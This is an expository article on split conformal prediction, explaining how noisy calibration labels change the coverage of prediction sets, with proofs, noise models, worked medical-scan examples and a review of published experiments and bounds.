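# Conformal prediction when the calibration labels are noisy

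## Conformal prediction and what wrong calibration labels change

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible answers. The user picks a probability in advance, say 90%, and the set contains the right answer with at least that probability. Less confident predictions tend to give larger sets. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their students developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the version in general use, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors.

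The method sets its cut-off using a batch of labeled examples. People or instruments recorded those labels, and in practice some are wrong. The 90% guarantee then applies to the label that would have been recorded, which may not be the true one.

### How split conformal prediction works

For example, a trained classifier might sort medical scans as normal, benign or malignant and output a probability for each class. The user sets aside n labelled scans that the model never saw in training. These form the calibration set, which is used only to compute one number. The procedure has four steps.

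1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y looks implausible for input x. One minus the model's probability for y will do.
2. Compute the score of every calibration scan with its own label, s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the miscoverage level, the share of misses the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. This k-th smallest score is the threshold q.
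4. For a new scan x, compute s(x, y) for every possible label y and keep the labels that score at most q. They make up the prediction set C(x).

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, k = ⌈1000 × 0.9⌉ = 900, so q is the 900th smallest of the 999 scores.

The n+1 in step 3 is a small correction that matters most when n is small. With α = 0.1 and 100 calibration scans, the formula picks the 91st smallest score. Without the correction it would pick the 90th, which would cover a new label only 90 times in 101, or 89.1%. With fewer than nine calibration scans, k is larger than n, so no such score exists and the threshold becomes infinite. Every set then contains all three labels, which meets the coverage guarantee but gives no information about the scan.

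### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is a counting argument about ranks, and label noise breaks it at one identifiable step. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) gives a compact version.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new scan paired with its own label. Sₙ₊₁ exists, but nobody can compute it yet because the label is missing. We assume the n+1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The user fixed the score function before looking at any of these examples, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too.

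Now rank all n+1 scores from smallest to largest and break ties at random. No position is likelier than any other for the new score, so its rank R is uniform on 1, …, n+1. If R is at most k, then at most k−1 calibration scores come before the new one. The k-th smallest calibration score, which is q, is therefore at least as large as Sₙ₊₁, and the right label is in the set. So

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ P(R ≤ k) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

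When ties have probability zero, the first inequality becomes an equality, because a rank above k means that at least k calibration scores are below Sₙ₊₁, so the set excludes the true label. Coverage is then exactly k/(n+1), which exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1). In the example, it is 900/1000, or 90%. Ties can only raise coverage, because the set keeps labels that score exactly q.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that the result holds for any given trained model, not just on average over training runs. A bad model produces large sets. In the extreme case, described by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the scores are random noise and the set is a random sample of the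 labels, just big enough to reach the target coverage.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Any one calibration set gives a threshold whose true coverage is slightly above or below 90%. If the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋. For n = 999 and α = 0.1, that is Beta(900, 100), which has mean 0.9 and standard deviation just under 0.01. Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage usually stays between 88% and 92% with about 1,000 calibration examples, and they suggest that number as a rule of thumb.

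### Two scores for classification

Suppose that the model gives a scan the probabilities 0.60 for normal, 0.30 for benign and 0.10 for malignant.

The simplest score is one minus the predicted probability, known as the HPS (homogeneous prediction sets) score. The three labels score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. If calibration gives q = 0.75, the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.25, which here is {normal, benign}. Some authors use minus the probability instead, which shifts all scores by the same constant and leaves the sets unchanged.

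Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed the other common score, which later work calls adaptive prediction sets, or APS. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, one could build the set by adding labels from most to least likely until their total probability passed 1−α. A label's APS score is the running total once that label is added, which is 0.60 for normal, 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 for benign, and 1.00 for malignant. Real models' probabilities are never exactly right, so the user calibrates a threshold on these scores as before. If the 900th smallest calibration score is 0.95, the set is again {normal, benign}.

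That is the non-random form. The original form counts only a random fraction U of the label's own probability, with U uniform between 0 and 1. For the same scan and U = 0.5, the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. The random fraction spreads the scores out and avoids ties, but the same scan may get different sets on different runs.

Both scores carry the same guarantee, but their misses are spread differently across inputs. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, HPS gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover too little on hard groups of inputs and too much on easy ones. APS uses the whole list of probabilities and is meant to make coverage more even across these groups.

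### Marginal and label-conditional coverage

The guarantee so far concerns marginal coverage, the probability that a set contains the right answer, averaged over all cases. The sets can therefore miss the right answer much more often for some cases than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Sets that always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second have 90% coverage. The same can happen with classes. If a tenth of all scans are malignant, a procedure could miss every malignant scan and still meet a 90% coverage target.

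Label-conditional coverage rules that out. It requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1−α for each class y. The user sorts the calibration scans by class and computes one threshold per class. If 99 of the 999 scans are malignant, the malignant threshold is the ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90th smallest of their scores. The class of a new scan is unknown, so the procedure computes a score for every possible label and includes each label whose score is no higher than that label's threshold. Suppose the model often gives malignant scans a low probability of malignancy, so that their HPS threshold is 0.95. The scan above, whose score for "malignant" was 0.90, would then have "malignant" in its set.

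This procedure needs enough data from every class. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a class needs roughly 1/α calibration examples before the procedure can ever exclude it, so a class with only a handful of examples ends up in every prediction set. They also prove that, without assumptions on the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input and still return informative sets when inputs are continuous.

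### What happens when the recorded label may be wrong

Let Y now be the clean label, which the sets should contain, and Ỹ the recorded, noisy label. The user has only the pairs (Xᵢ, Ỹᵢ). Plain calibration runs the four steps on these pairs as if the labels were clean. It computes the scores s(Xᵢ, Ỹᵢ), sorts them and takes the k-th smallest. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the resulting sets cover the clean label of a new case.

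The proof still holds with Ỹ in place of Y. The new scan has a noisy label Ỹₙ₊₁, the one that the same recording process would have produced for it. The score of this label is exchangeable with the n calibration scores, so its rank is uniform and the rest of the proof follows. Plain calibration therefore guarantees noisy coverage: P(Ỹₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1−α. With the clean label, the proof fails at its first step. The score s(Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) comes from a different distribution than the n calibration scores, so its rank among them need not be uniform.

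Noisy coverage alone does not determine clean coverage. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new scans would get a wrong recorded label and that the sets contain 900 of the 1,000 recorded labels, so noisy coverage is 90%. If the 100 misses are exactly the 100 wrong labels, and the sets contain the right label for each of those scans, clean coverage is 100%. If instead the sets contain all 100 wrong labels but leave out the right ones, the 100 misses fall on scans with correct labels, and clean coverage is 80%. Clean coverage is higher than noisy coverage in some real problems and lower in others, depending on how the noise moves the scores.

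The usual check on an implementation does not detect whether label noise has changed coverage of the true labels. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the held-out data at random many times, calibrating on one part, measuring coverage on the other, and confirming that the average is close to 1−α. If both parts have the same noise, this check measures coverage of the noisy labels, so the average can be close to 1−α even when coverage of the true labels is not. Detecting the difference requires some clean labels or knowledge of the noise.

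A better score does not solve the problem by itself either. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) replaces the score of each noisy label with an estimate of the clean label's score and calibrates on these estimates, but states that the resulting guarantee still applies to the noisy labelled data. The rank argument always gives a guarantee for the kind of example used in the calibration set.

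The same problem is worse for label-conditional calibration, because the user can only group scans by their recorded (noisy) label. The "malignant" group is missing the malignant scans recorded as benign, and it may include benign scans recorded as malignant. The method still guarantees coverage of the noisy label within each noisy class, but not of the clean label within each clean class. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) mainly targets label-conditional coverage of the clean label, which requires further assumptions about the noise.

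Errors in the training labels may well make the model worse, and so make the prediction sets larger. But if the calibration labels are clean, the coverage guarantee for the clean label still holds, because it applies to any model.

### Which label should the sets cover?

Whether a label counts as clean depends on what the user wants to predict. Until the user chooses that target, the disagreement rate r, the probability that Ỹ differs from Y, is undefined. For the scans, the target could be one radiologist's opinion, a panel's majority view, or the result of a later biopsy. If the sets only have to predict what a single radiologist would write, and single radiologists labelled the calibration set, the labels have no noise and plain calibration is correct. Sesia and colleagues point out that Cauchois and co-authors work in this setting, calibrating on imperfect labels and aiming to cover labels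 with the same kind of imperfection. If the target is the panel's view, the single opinions become noisy. Einbinder and colleagues measure this kind of noise in ordinary photographs using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with labels from about 50 people each. They calibrate on one person's label and try to cover the majority vote, which differs from that label on roughly 5% of the images. If the target is an expert's finding, even the majority vote may be wrong, and more votes from the same crowd will not necessarily reveal the error. Choosing a target can be hard in medicine. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* that doctors who label the same image may disagree about the diagnosis, so that the ground truth itself varies.

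### Models of the noise

Inferring clean coverage from noisy coverage requires an assumption about how Ỹ arises from Y. The standard assumptions in the literature differ mainly in what the error probabilities may depend on.

Uniform noise is the simplest kind. With probability ε, the recording process replaces the label with a uniform draw from all K classes. The draw can match the original label, so the disagreement rate is r = ε(K−1)/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, r is 0.045. The natural example is deliberate randomisation, where an organisation replaces some sensitive answers at random to protect the people who gave them. The organisation knows ε because it chose it. Sesia and colleagues name such anonymised data among their motivations. The definition of ε varies between papers and sometimes within one. Einbinder and colleagues use the definition above in their theory, but in their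 synthetic experiments they flip the label to a different class with probability ε, which makes r equal to ε.

Human labeling errors are rarely uniform across classes. Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each recorded label depends on the true class. These probabilities form a transition matrix T, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a case of true class i gets the recorded label j, so each row sums to one. For the scans, T might look like this.

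| True class | Recorded normal | Recorded benign | Recorded malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Malignant | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Let 70% of scans be normal, 20% benign and 10% malignant. The disagreement rate, the share of all labels that are wrong, is then 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.03. This single rate doesn't show that a fifth of the malignant scans are mislabeled, or that nearly a tenth of the scans labeled benign (0.02 out of 0.21) are malignant. Einbinder and colleagues simulate a harsher pattern, in which the rarest class gets the label of the most frequent one, and they consider it plausible for medical data where few cases are abnormal. Uniform noise is the special case of T with ε/K in every off-diagonal cell.

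The formal condition behind T is that Ỹ is independent of X given Y. For example, a blurred malignant scan must be exactly as likely to get a wrong label as a sharp malignant scan. Sesia and colleagues show that, under this condition, the inputs recorded under any one label are a mixture of the inputs from the true classes, with fixed weights, which makes the problem tractable.

Input-dependent noise drops the condition. The annotator might mislabel 2% of the sharp malignant scans and 40% of the blurred ones, so each input x has its own matrix T(x) and its own disagreement rate r(x). This is probably closest to how people make mistakes, since what makes a case hard is visible in the input. It is also much harder to handle. A matrix averaged over all scans may match the overall error rates perfectly, but it describes neither the sharp scans nor the blurred ones, and the model's scores are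 sensitive to that difference.

For numerical labels, such as the diameter of a tumour, the usual model is additive, Ỹ = Y + Z, where Z is a random error. A common score is the distance |y − f(x)| between a value y and the model's prediction f(x), which makes the prediction set the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) simulates this noise by training a model on clean data and adding noise of level σ = 0.2 to the calibration labels alone. Einbinder and colleagues use a naturally occurring example, ratings of photographs on a scale from 1 to 10. The clean label is the average over about 200 raters, and the noisy label is the average over 10 of them picked at random. Their main coverage result for the additive model assumes that Z is symmetric around zero, though its spread may change with the input. The result therefore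 does not cover a measuring device that always reads two millimetres too long, even though its error is additive.

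## When noisy labels make the sets cover more than promised

Wrong calibration labels often make prediction sets too large, so they contain the true label more often than the user intended. A wrong label usually fits the model's predictions poorly and gets a high score, and high scores in the calibration set raise the threshold.

Suppose that 50 of 999 calibration scans have a wrong label, that the errors fell on scans at random, and that every wrong label scores higher than all the right ones. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, which is also the 900th smallest among the 949 correctly labelled scans. By the rank argument, the sets contain the true label of a new scan with probability 900/950, or 94.7%, instead of 90%.

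Real noise rarely separates the scores so neatly, because some wrong labels fit the model's predictions well and score low. Clean coverage still stays at or above the target if the noisy scores as a group are higher than the clean ones.

### Noisy scores that are higher than clean scores

Let S = s(X, Y) be the clean score of a new case and S̃ = s(X, Ỹ) its noisy score. The central theorem of Einbinder and colleagues assumes that

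P(S̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(S ≤ t) for every number t.

Plain calibration has clean coverage of at least 1−α if the noisy score S̃ stochastically dominates the clean score S, meaning that at every cut-off, S̃ is no more likely than S to fall at or below it. This condition compares the two distributions, so individual cases may have noisy scores below their clean scores, as long as other cases offset them.

The proof is short. The calibration set fixes the threshold q, and the new case is independent of the calibration set. For any given calibration set we can therefore treat q as a constant and put t = q in the assumption:

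P(S ≤ q | q) ≥ P(S̃ ≤ q | q).

The left side is the clean coverage that this calibration set gives, and the right side is its noisy coverage. Averaging over all possible calibration sets turns the right side into the ordinary noisy coverage, which is at least 1−α by the rank argument. The average clean coverage is therefore at least 1−α too.

The same steps give an upper limit on clean coverage. Let u be the largest amount by which P(S ≤ t) exceeds P(S̃ ≤ t) at any t. If the scores have no ties, clean coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1) + u. The two scores of a case can differ only when its two labels differ, so u is at most the disagreement rate r. Wrong labels on 5% of cases can therefore add at most about five percentage points of coverage, but they can enlarge the sets by far more, as the uniform noise example will show.

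The proof uses the assumption only at the values q takes. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is nearly always close to the 90th percentile of the noisy scores, so it doesn't matter which distribution is higher far below that point. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) relies on a theorem restricted in this way, where coverage carries over from noisy to true labels for all miscoverage levels up to a limit α*.

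A user cannot check the condition directly, because the clean scores are unknown. Einbinder and colleagues therefore conclude that each task and each kind of noise needs its own analysis. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the condition holds for the usual scores when the noise is dispersive, meaning it spreads out the distribution of the label at a given input.

For class-dependent noise, we can split the condition by class. In the earlier table of error rates, a malignant scan gets the label "benign" with probability 0.20 and otherwise keeps the right label. Scans that keep their label have the same clean and noisy scores, so the noisy scores of malignant scans dominate the clean ones exactly when, among malignant scans, the score of "benign" dominates the score of "malignant". If a comparison of this kind holds for every class, the theorem applies whatever the class frequencies are.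 Einbinder and colleagues prove a class-by-class condition of this type, and they add that determining which noise satisfies it requires assumptions about the model and the score. A model that assigns "benign" a higher probability than "malignant" for most malignant scans would violate it, and coverage can then fall below the target.

### Noise that flattens the class probabilities

We can also state conditions on the labels themselves. For an input x, let pᵢ be the probability that its clean label is i and p̃ᵢ the probability that its noisy label is i. Einbinder and colleagues assume the following at every input.

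1. Each noisy probability is at least as close to 1/K as the clean one: |p̃ᵢ − 1/K| ≤ |pᵢ − 1/K|.
2. The noise keeps the ranking, so the classes have the same order from most to least likely before and after.
3. The prediction set holds the likeliest labels, meaning that no label outside the set has a higher noisy probability than a label inside it.

Clean coverage is then at least 1−α.

For the proof, let dᵢ = pᵢ − p̃ᵢ be the amount of probability that class i loses to the noise, which is negative if the class gains. The chance that a set C contains the clean label minus the chance that it contains the noisy label is the sum of dᵢ over the classes in C, so we need to show that this sum is never negative. The first condition implies that classes with pᵢ above 1/K can only lose probability and classes below 1/K can only gain it. The dᵢ add up to zero over all K classes, because the pᵢ and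 the p̃ᵢ each add up to one. The other two conditions imply that C consists of the m likeliest classes for some m. There are two cases.

- If every class in C has pᵢ of at least 1/K, then no class in C has gained probability. Every dᵢ in the sum is zero or positive, and so is the sum.
- If C also holds a class with pᵢ below 1/K, then every class outside C is below 1/K as well, and none of them has lost probability. Whatever they gained came from the classes in C. The sum over C is again zero or positive.

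For every input, the set is therefore at least as likely to contain the clean label as the noisy one. Averaging over inputs and calibration sets gives clean coverage of at least 1−α.

If a scan has clean probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for benign and 0.10 for malignant, uniform noise with ε = 0.3 changes them to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17. The set {normal} falls under the first case, and contains the clean label with probability 0.70 and the noisy label with probability 0.59. The set {normal, benign} falls under the second case because the probability of benign is below 1/3. Noise raises the probability of malignant, the only label outside this set, by 0.07, so the probability that the set contains the label falls by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.83.

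The third condition concerns the model. Both HPS and APS admit labels in the order of the model's probabilities, so the sets hold the likeliest labels whenever the model ranks the classes correctly, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. The model has to match the ranking of the noisy labels, and Einbinder and colleagues argue that a model trained on plenty of noisy data should roughly do so. No real model ranks ten or a hundred classes correctly at every input, but the proof only requires that noise lower the total probability of the classes in the set. Swapping two classes therefore makes no difference if both are inside the set or both are outside it.

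The published result includes an unreliable upper bound on clean coverage. The bound is 1−α + 1/(n+1) plus half the sum, over classes, of the absolute difference between each class's frequency among noisy labels and among clean ones. If all classes are equally common, uniform noise leaves these frequencies unchanged, so the bound would rule out over-coverage beyond 1/(n+1), which contradicts the exact calculation below. The differences must be computed at each input and then averaged, because otherwise gains at some inputs cancel losses at others. For uniform noise, Einbinder and colleagues also give a bound that does hold, with the disagreement rate r = ε(K−1)/K in place of the half-sum.

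### Uniform noise, worked exactly

If the noise is uniform, one can calculate clean coverage instead of bounding it. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) starts from an equation that holds for any model and any score.

Let U be the uniform draw that replaces the clean label with probability ε. Whether a replacement happens does not depend on the case, so for any fixed threshold q,

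P(Ỹ ∈ C(X)) = (1−ε) P(Y ∈ C(X)) + ε P(U ∈ C(X)).

A uniform draw lands in a set of size |C(x)| with probability |C(x)|/K. Averaged over inputs, this is the mean set size divided by K. We call it the mean set fraction G(q). The equation becomes

noisy coverage = (1−ε) × clean coverage + ε G(q).

Plain calibration sets noisy coverage to 1−α, apart from the small rounding term. Solving for clean coverage gives

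clean coverage = (1 − α − ε G(q)) / (1−ε) = 1 − α + ε (1 − α − G(q)) / (1−ε).

When G(q) is below 1−α, the last term is positive and plain calibration covers too much. Correspondingly, Penso and colleagues prove that the plain threshold is at least as high as the corrected one exactly when the mean set fraction is at most 1−α.

For example, let K = 10, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and let the sets hold 1.2 labels on average, so that G(q) = 0.12. Clean coverage is then (0.9 − 0.05 × 0.12)/0.95 = 0.894/0.95, or about 94.1%. This is about four points above the promised 90% because random labels account for nearly half of the permitted misses. Plain calibration allows 1,000 misses in 10,000 new cases. Of those cases, 500 would get a random label, and the sets miss 88% of these labels, or 440. That leaves 560 misses for the 9,500 cases with correct labels, a miss rate of 5.9%.

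The condition G(q) < 1−α is easy to meet. With ten classes and a 90% target, it fails only if the sets hold nine or more labels on average. With two classes the limit is 1.8 labels, which a weak model could conceivably reach. In the equation, noisy coverage is a weighted average of clean coverage and G(q), so clean coverage is above noisy coverage exactly when it is above G(q). G(q) is also the coverage that would result from replacing each prediction set with a random set of the same size. Under uniform noise, a model therefore over-covers if its sets do better than these random sets and under-covers if they do worse. If the model's scores are unrelated to the labels, G(q) and clean coverage both equal 1−α.

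This is a much weaker requirement than a correct ranking at every input, and a user can test it. Computing G(q) requires only the model's scores for a sample of inputs, without labels. If the user also knows ε, as an organisation that randomised its own data does, the formula gives the actual clean coverage. But the result concerns only marginal coverage, so coverage for individual classes can still be lower than promised.

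### How large the sets become

Over-coverage is a problem even though it makes the set less likely to miss the right answer, because the purpose of a prediction set is to rule answers out. Penso and colleagues give the example of a doctor using the set to narrow down diagnoses, and they criticise plain calibration for returning large sets when there are many classes.

Einbinder and colleagues analyse how the sets grow for an ideal model that knows the true class probabilities. Without noise, the model adds labels to the set from most to least likely until their total probability reaches 1−α. Uniform noise changes the total for the top k labels from P to (1−ε)P + εk/K. Since the top k labels always have at least k/K of the probability, the new total is never higher than the old one, and the set may need more labels to reach the target. Suppose that K = 10 and the two most likely labels for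 a photograph are "cat", with probability 0.92, and "dog", with 0.05. Without noise, the set for a 90% target is {cat}. With ε = 0.05, the total for "cat" drops to 0.879, so the set must also include "dog", which brings the total to 0.9315.

One extra label is a modest increase in set size, but the increase grows steeply as ε approaches α, because the random labels then use up almost all the permitted misses. If the sets hold only a tiny fraction of the labels, G(q) is close to zero and clean coverage is close to (1−α)/(1−ε). With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.08, this is 97.8%, so a user who wanted 90% coverage gets the larger sets that 97.8% requires.

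When ε is larger than α, small sets become impossible however good the model is. Clean coverage cannot exceed 1, so the equation for noisy coverage gives

1 − α ≤ (1−ε) + ε G(q), and therefore G(q) ≥ 1 − α/ε.

With K = 100, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the mean set fraction is at least 0.5, or an average of 50 labels per set. A fifth of the recorded labels are random, and the sets may miss at most a tenth of all recorded labels. Even if the sets never miss a correct label, they must contain at least half of the random ones, which requires them to include at least half of all labels on average. With a perfect classifier, one-label sets would cover 100% of the clean labels but only 80.2% of the noisy ones, so plain calibration adds about 49 useless labels to the average set.

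The next table gives both effects for a 90% target. The middle column applies when the sets hold a negligible fraction of the labels.

| ε | Clean coverage with very small sets | Minimum mean set size for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 91.8% | No minimum from this bound |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | No minimum from this bound |
| 0.08 | 97.8% | No minimum from this bound |
| 0.12 | Very small sets impossible | 16.7 |
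| 0.15 | Very small sets impossible | 33.3 |
| 0.20 | Very small sets impossible | 50 |

The noise level at which the minimum applies depends on the target coverage. For a 95% target, it applies as soon as ε exceeds 0.05. A stricter target therefore makes plain calibration much more wasteful on noisy labels, even though it seems like the cautious choice. If ε is known, one can instead solve the equation for the threshold that gives the desired clean coverage. Penso and colleagues do this, as does *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

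### Simulations with ten classes

Einbinder and colleagues tested plain calibration on artificial data, where they knew the clean labels and controlled the noise. Each input consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers. Ten linear functions of the input, with randomly drawn coefficients, determine the probabilities of the ten classes. They used 50,000 data points for training and randomly split another 10,000 equally between calibration and testing. They corrupted 5% of the training and calibration labels and left the test labels clean. They compared a two-layer neural network with an "oracle" that uses the true class probabilities, tested both with HPS and APS at a 90% target, and repeated the split 100 times. With clean labels, every combination reached 90% coverage.

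In the first noise model, a corrupted label becomes one of the other nine classes with equal probability. The oracle's clean coverage rose to around 94%, as the exact equation predicts, and the neural network's coverage was similar. Moving 5% of labels to a different class is the same as uniform noise with ε = 0.05 × 10/9 ≈ 0.056. For this ε and mean set sizes between one and two labels, the equation gives clean coverage between 94.1% and 94.7%.

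The second noise model is closer to human error. The authors computed the oracle's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each of the others, and scaled it so that 5% of labels changed. Classes that are hard to tell apart swap labels more often under this model. Their classification theorem does not cover this noise, yet coverage again rose to about the same level as with uniform noise. The class-by-class condition suggests why. This noise picks the wrong label by class, regardless of the particular input. An input that clearly belongs to class 3 may be labeled 7 because 3s and 7s are often similar, even though 7 has a high score for that input. People make such mistakes mainly on ambiguous inputs, where the wrong label scores lower, so this simulation may exaggerate how much human errors raise the threshold.

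A third noise model, which gave the rarest class the label of the most frequent one, reduced coverage. The overall error rate was 5% in all three runs, so a user cannot predict from that rate alone whether coverage will rise or fall.

### One annotator against the majority of fifty

The main test with real labelling errors is the CIFAR-10H experiment. Einbinder and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, then calibrated it with APS on 2,000 random images, each with one annotator's label. They tested it on the remaining 8,000 images against the majority label, and repeated the experiment 30 times. With a 90% target, coverage was 90% when they calibrated on majority labels and about 93%, with larger sets, when they used the single annotator's labels.

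These numbers are close to the simulation's, with ten classes, 5% disagreement and a 90% target. Uniform noise would have produced 94% to 95% coverage for sets of one to two labels. The increase here is smaller, as one would expect if human mistakes tend to fall on labels to which the model also gives a relatively high probability, since such mistakes raise the threshold less. Clean and noisy coverage can differ only on the 5% of images where the labels differ, and the gap is about three points. Among these images, the share whose sets contain the majority label but not the annotator's must therefore exceed the share whose sets contain the annotator's label but not the majority label by about 60 percentage points.

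Using the majority label as the target favours this outcome. The majority label is the annotators' most common answer, so individual annotators' answers scatter around it and the noise is dispersive by construction. CIFAR-10H therefore supports plain calibration when individuals deviate from a consensus, but it provides no evidence about errors in the consensus itself.

A later experiment on the same images confirms that label noise inflates the prediction sets. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) applied an automatic cleaning method that reduced the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. At every calibration set size from 500 to 9,500 images, calibrating on the cleaned labels gave smaller prediction sets than calibrating on the original ones. Coverage stayed above the 90% target, so the larger sets were not needed to reach it.

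### How the claim narrowed from 2022 to 2024

The work behind these results exists in several versions, which make different claims. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues argued that plain calibration covers the true label unless someone designs the noise to defeat it, and considered correction "unnecessary except for pathological data distributions or noise sources". In 2023, Feldman and colleagues added "dispersive" to the title, but in the abstract they still expected trouble only in adversarial cases. The abstract of the 2024 journal version limits the claim to noise that is "dispersive and increases variability". Older links may still lead to the 2022 text, so anyone who cites this work as evidence that plain calibration is safe should check which version they have.

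The 2022 classification results covered only uniform noise, and the one for HPS also required a model that outputs the exact noisy class probabilities and an ε of at most (1 − 1/K)². The more general 2024 theorem holds for any score that orders the labels correctly, under any noise that flattens the class probabilities but keeps their ranking.

The experiments do less to explain the change of wording, because the 2022 preprint already contained the run in which rare classes were mislabeled as the most frequent class and coverage fell. Einbinder and colleagues described that pattern as "not uncommon" in medical applications, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only pathological noise needs correction. In the main text of the journal article, they still write that plain calibration works without modification in most practical settings, but their evidence for "most" is a small number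 of datasets and noise models that they chose.

Sesia and colleagues say the robustness result is specific to a narrow model of random corruption. Their own analysis makes no assumption about how the errors arise. It expresses the change in coverage in terms of the difference between the clean and noisy score distributions, which can be positive or negative.

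## When noisy labels make the sets cover less than promised

Plain calibration covers too little when the wrong labels fit the model's predictions better than the right labels do. These wrong labels get low scores and pull the threshold down, so the sets leave out true labels that clean calibration would have kept. The disagreement rate r limits how far coverage can fall, whatever the noise is like.

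### The most that wrong labels can cost

Let C be the prediction set of a new case. Clean coverage counts the cases where C contains both labels and those where it contains only the clean label Y. Noisy coverage counts the cases with both labels and those with only the noisy label Ỹ. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases with both:

clean coverage − noisy coverage = P(Y ∈ C, Ỹ ∉ C) − P(Ỹ ∈ C, Y ∉ C).

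This identity holds for every model, every score and every kind of noise. Where the two labels agree, C contains both or neither, so only mislabelled cases contribute to the difference. Coverage falls if C contains the wrong label but not the right one more often than the reverse.

The last term counts only cases where the labels differ, so it is at most r. The term before it is at least zero. Therefore

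clean coverage ≥ noisy coverage − r ≥ 1 − α − r.

With a 90% target and wrong labels on 3% of cases, clean coverage is at least 87%. A user who knows r can offset this possible loss by calibrating at α − r instead of α. Noisy coverage is then at least 1 − α + r, and clean coverage is at least 1 − α. For 999 scans, α = 0.1 and r = 0.03, the threshold becomes the 930th smallest score instead of the 900th. The user doesn't need a transition matrix or to know which scans have wrong labels. A user who doesn't know r exactly can use an upper limit on it, for instance from an audit of some of the labels.

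However, the correction is useful only when r is below α. If r equals α, the threshold is infinite and every set contains all labels, so a user who wants 95% coverage gets nothing useful from the correction if 5% of the labels are wrong. When r is just below α, the correction needs more data. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.09, the user calibrates at α − r = 0.01, which requires at least 99 examples for a finite threshold.

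It also protects against the worst possible noise even when the actual noise is harmless. With uniform noise, ten classes and ε = 0.05, as before, r is 0.045 and plain calibration already gave about 94% coverage. Calibrating at 0.055 raises noisy coverage to 94.5%. If the sets then hold 1.5 labels on average, the exact equation for uniform noise gives a clean coverage of (0.945 − 0.05 × 0.15)/0.95, or 98.7%, although the user asked for only 90%.

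r can be large even when coverage doesn't fall. Two radiologists from the same pool may disagree on 20% of scans, but if the sets are calibrated on one radiologist's labels and only have to cover the other's, the two terms of the identity are equal and no coverage is lost. The loss depends on how much the label probabilities at each input differ between the calibration labels and the labels the sets have to cover.

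### Bounds for data that are not exchangeable

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) bound the loss of coverage in a much more general setting, where the calibration data may differ from the new case for any reason, such as drift in electricity use over time. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

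Their proof swaps the new example with one of the calibration examples. Under exchangeability, the swap leaves the distribution of the list of scores unchanged. Without exchangeability, each of the n possible swaps can change this distribution, and the loss of coverage is at most the sum of the n distances between the original and swapped distributions, divided by n+1. If the examples are independent, each of these distances is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped examples.

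With noisy labels, the calibration examples are pairs (X, Ỹ) and the new example is a pair (X, Y). The two labels agree with probability 1 − r, so the distance between the two distributions is at most r. The bound of Barber and colleagues therefore allows a coverage loss of 2rn/(n+1), nearly twice the r that follows from the identity. Their bound is looser because it also holds when every calibration example has a different distribution.

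*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) removes the factor of two when all calibration examples come from one distribution, as they usually do under label noise. It also replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distributions of S̃ and S. This distance is the largest gap between P(S̃ ≤ t) and P(S ≤ t) at any cut-off t, and it is never larger than r. The result assumes independent scores without ties, but the lower bound on coverage also follows from the step behind the dominance theorem: for a fixed threshold q, P(S ≤ q) is at least P(S̃ ≤ q) minus the largest gap.

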